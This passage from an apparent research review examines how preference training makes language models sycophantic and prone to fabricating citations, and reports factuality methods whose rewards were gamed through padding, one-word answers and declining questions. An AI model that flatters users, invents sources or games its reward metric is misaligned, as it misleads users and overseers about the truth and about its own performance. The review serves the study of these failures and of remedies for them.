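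The second theorem shows that when training is weak, only the average scores matter, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Strong training depends much more on the few answers with the highest scores. Suppose corrections all score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10% are charming enough to score 4. Agreeing answers then score lower on average, at −0.5. With b = 0.1, the first chatbot's agreement rate falls from 20% to 19%, but with b = 1 it rises to 59%. A developer who tried a little training and saw agreement fall could be badly misled about what more training would do. A third theorem shows that much the same thing happens if the developer doesn't train the chatbot but has it write several answers to each prompt and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

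The next result connects the score gap back to the labels. Take every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correction, and let P be the share of annotators who choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators, agreeing answers get the higher average score exactly when the average of

log [P / (1 − P)]

is above zero. This isn't the same as annotators usually preferring agreement. Suppose an agreeing answer beats nine mediocre corrections with 60% of the vote each, and gets 1% against a tenth that is excellent. It wins nine comparisons out of ten, but the average comes to −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average score. An audit that counts how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, as Bhattacharjee's does, therefore can't by itself predict which way training will go. If the Bradley-Terry model fits only roughly, a fifth theorem says that the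 average has to clear zero by a margin that grows with the misfit.

To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the reward model gave higher average scores to agreement or correction. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. As they increased the number of answers to pick from, agreement became more common on the first group of prompts and rarer on the second. This is unsurprising, since choosing by score brings more of whatever scores well, though sorting the prompts using a different model's answers makes the test less circular. The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't have.

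In the best-known real case, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 that had made the model sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI said that training had put too much weight on short-term preference signals. The theory would predict this sycophancy if those signals favoured agreement. But this is one company's account of one update and, like the experiments on flattering answers, it does not show whether people favoured the flattery because they enjoyed it or because it convinced them.

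Fake citations are another possible example, and a purer case of false belief, since hardly anyone wants a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. An annotator who doesn't look up a citation will assume that the claim has a source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked twelve versions of openly available models 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine. Some versions had only learned to predict text, and others had been through various stages of further training. The rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8% before further training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the versions with further training but not in the others, a difference of 47.8 points. Asking only for a longer answer had a much smaller effect, so the increase wasn't simply due to longer answers.

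Naboulsi also built a crude preference model that used only surface features of the citations, not whether they existed. It preferred the trained versions' output 86% of the time, mostly because it favored more citations, as an annotator in a hurry might.

Still, Naboulsi himself concludes "possibly, but not proven". He preregistered a prediction that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, and it didn't, even after he added three more models. Another possible explanation is that further training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that can't produce real sources can only fulfill a request for citations by inventing them. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes only the reward during training.

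Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how a judge's values affect sycophancy, using an AI judge in place of annotators. They chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, they wrote one set of grading instructions that stressed it and another that stressed its opposite. The instructions stressing social harmony, for example, told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each set. After 1,000 steps, the models wrongly agreed 39.9% of the time when the instructions stressed the value and 36.9% when they stressed its opposite. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values.

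This is good evidence that a reward can cause sycophancy and that more training makes it worse. But the effect was small, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, sycophancy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. They got a bigger change without training, by placing a short profile of the user just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 points across 14 models. Labels may therefore contribute little to some of the sycophancy that users see.

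Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. The developer subtracts a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim, and the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising is

log(M₁ / M₀) / b

or zero if that is negative. In the first brain-myth example this equals 1, which cancels the gap exactly and leaves agreement at 20%. The chatbot gets no better than it was before training, but no worse. They didn't test the formula, though earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman had found that subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy. The catch is that the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer needs some way to check the facts.

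### Rewarding accuracy separately

If the developer has to check facts anyway, she could score accuracy on its own and leave annotators to judge everything else. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, tried a version of this on questions that came with relevant passages of text. Annotators marked which parts of an answer were irrelevant, which sentences the passages didn't support, and what was missing. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and added up the three scores:

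total reward = 0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × factuality + 0.3 × completeness

After the chatbot was trained on this total, the factuality model classified 81.6% of its sentences as error-free, compared with 78.1% after ordinary RLHF on overall preferences and 74.9% before either kind of training. These numbers aren't independent evidence, because the same factuality model supplied part of the training reward, but people who checked the answers also found the fewest factual errors with separate rewards. When the researchers left out the factuality reward, the share of error-free sentences on a development set fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, which was below the 73.5% measured before any reward training.

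Annotators also agreed with each other more about particular errors than about which answer was better overall. A reward model trained on overall preferences correctly predicted the annotators' choices 57% of the time, while the one for completeness did so 71% of the time. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per example to collect. Because annotators checked sentences against a passage, their own beliefs about the subject mattered much less.

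After splitting the scores, the developer still has to make a value judgement about how to weigh them. When Wu and colleagues put more weight on relevance, the chatbot wrote shorter answers with more factual errors. Reducing that weight made the answers more accurate but added padding. How much padding to accept for more accuracy is a matter of preference, which the developer can't settle by checking a passage.

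Where there is no passage to check against, a developer can try to estimate which annotators to trust. *Crowd-BT*, a method from 2013, gives each annotator k a reliability q. As *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets it out,

P(k prefers A to B) = q × σ(s_A − s_B) + (1 − q) × σ(s_B − s_A)

where s_A and s_B are the answers' scores and σ is the logistic function. An annotator with q = 1 follows the scores and one with q = 0 reverses them, so the method can detect someone who consistently gives backward answers and correct for it.

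This works well against vandals but poorly against popular myths. If we reverse the sign of every score and replace every q with 1 − q, the formula predicts exactly the same choices. Suppose seven annotators out of ten believe the common myths in a set of questions and three know they are false. The labels fit equally well whether the seven are reliable and the myths deserve high scores, or the three are reliable and the myths deserve low ones. A developer who assumes that most people are reliable will pick the first explanation and conclude that the three experts consistently choose the wrong answers. A few questions with known answers would show which explanation is correct, if people who are right about those are also right about the rest. But someone may know a lot about medicine and nothing about tax, so a single q for each person is crude.

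*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback should match her true values, given what she knows and how well she can judge. In tests on feedback that was likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those from existing methods. The method needs a good estimate of what the annotator knows, which is close to what Lang and Forré need for their belief models. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable feedback with small language models and people working under time pressure. They concluded that a developer with weak supervision gains more from improving the training labels than from optimising for the preferences.

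Several recent methods replace annotators with automatic checks that reward accuracy. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five methods for training models to be more accurate and couldn't fully reproduce the published results of any of them. When they applied each method to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and ran the same tests, none made the model substantially more accurate. Before this training, the model answered 41.6% of TruthfulQA questions correctly. Its score stayed within two points of that with three of the methods and fell to 23.1% and 17.0% with the other two.

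The rewards turned out to be easy to satisfy without being more accurate. One method, FactGRPO, mainly rewards

supported claims / (1 + all claims)

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones. An answer with 3 supported claims out of 4 gets 0.60, while one with 12 out of 16 gets 0.71, though three quarters of the claims are supported in both. The formula also gives full credit to true but irrelevant statements, which appeared in 36% of the method's biographies. A model trained with another method, FAITH, on short quiz answers tended to reply with a word or so when asked for a biography. A third method, KnowRL, improved its published score on one test partly because that score excludes questions the model declines to answer, and the model declined most of them.

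Such methods might still work. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, on a fairly small model, and often for less time than the original researchers had. They reproduced one method's gain in accuracy under its original conditions, although that method made the model less helpful than its developers had reported. Accuracy is also hard to measure. Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of a web search lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points, far more than most of the methods differed from each other.

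Wu's chatbot also had an easier task because it was given the relevant passages, so a reward for accuracy could teach it to stick to them. The models in the reproduction had to answer from memory. A reward for accuracy can teach such a model to leave out uncertain claims, but it can't supply facts the model never learned, such as who wrote a book.
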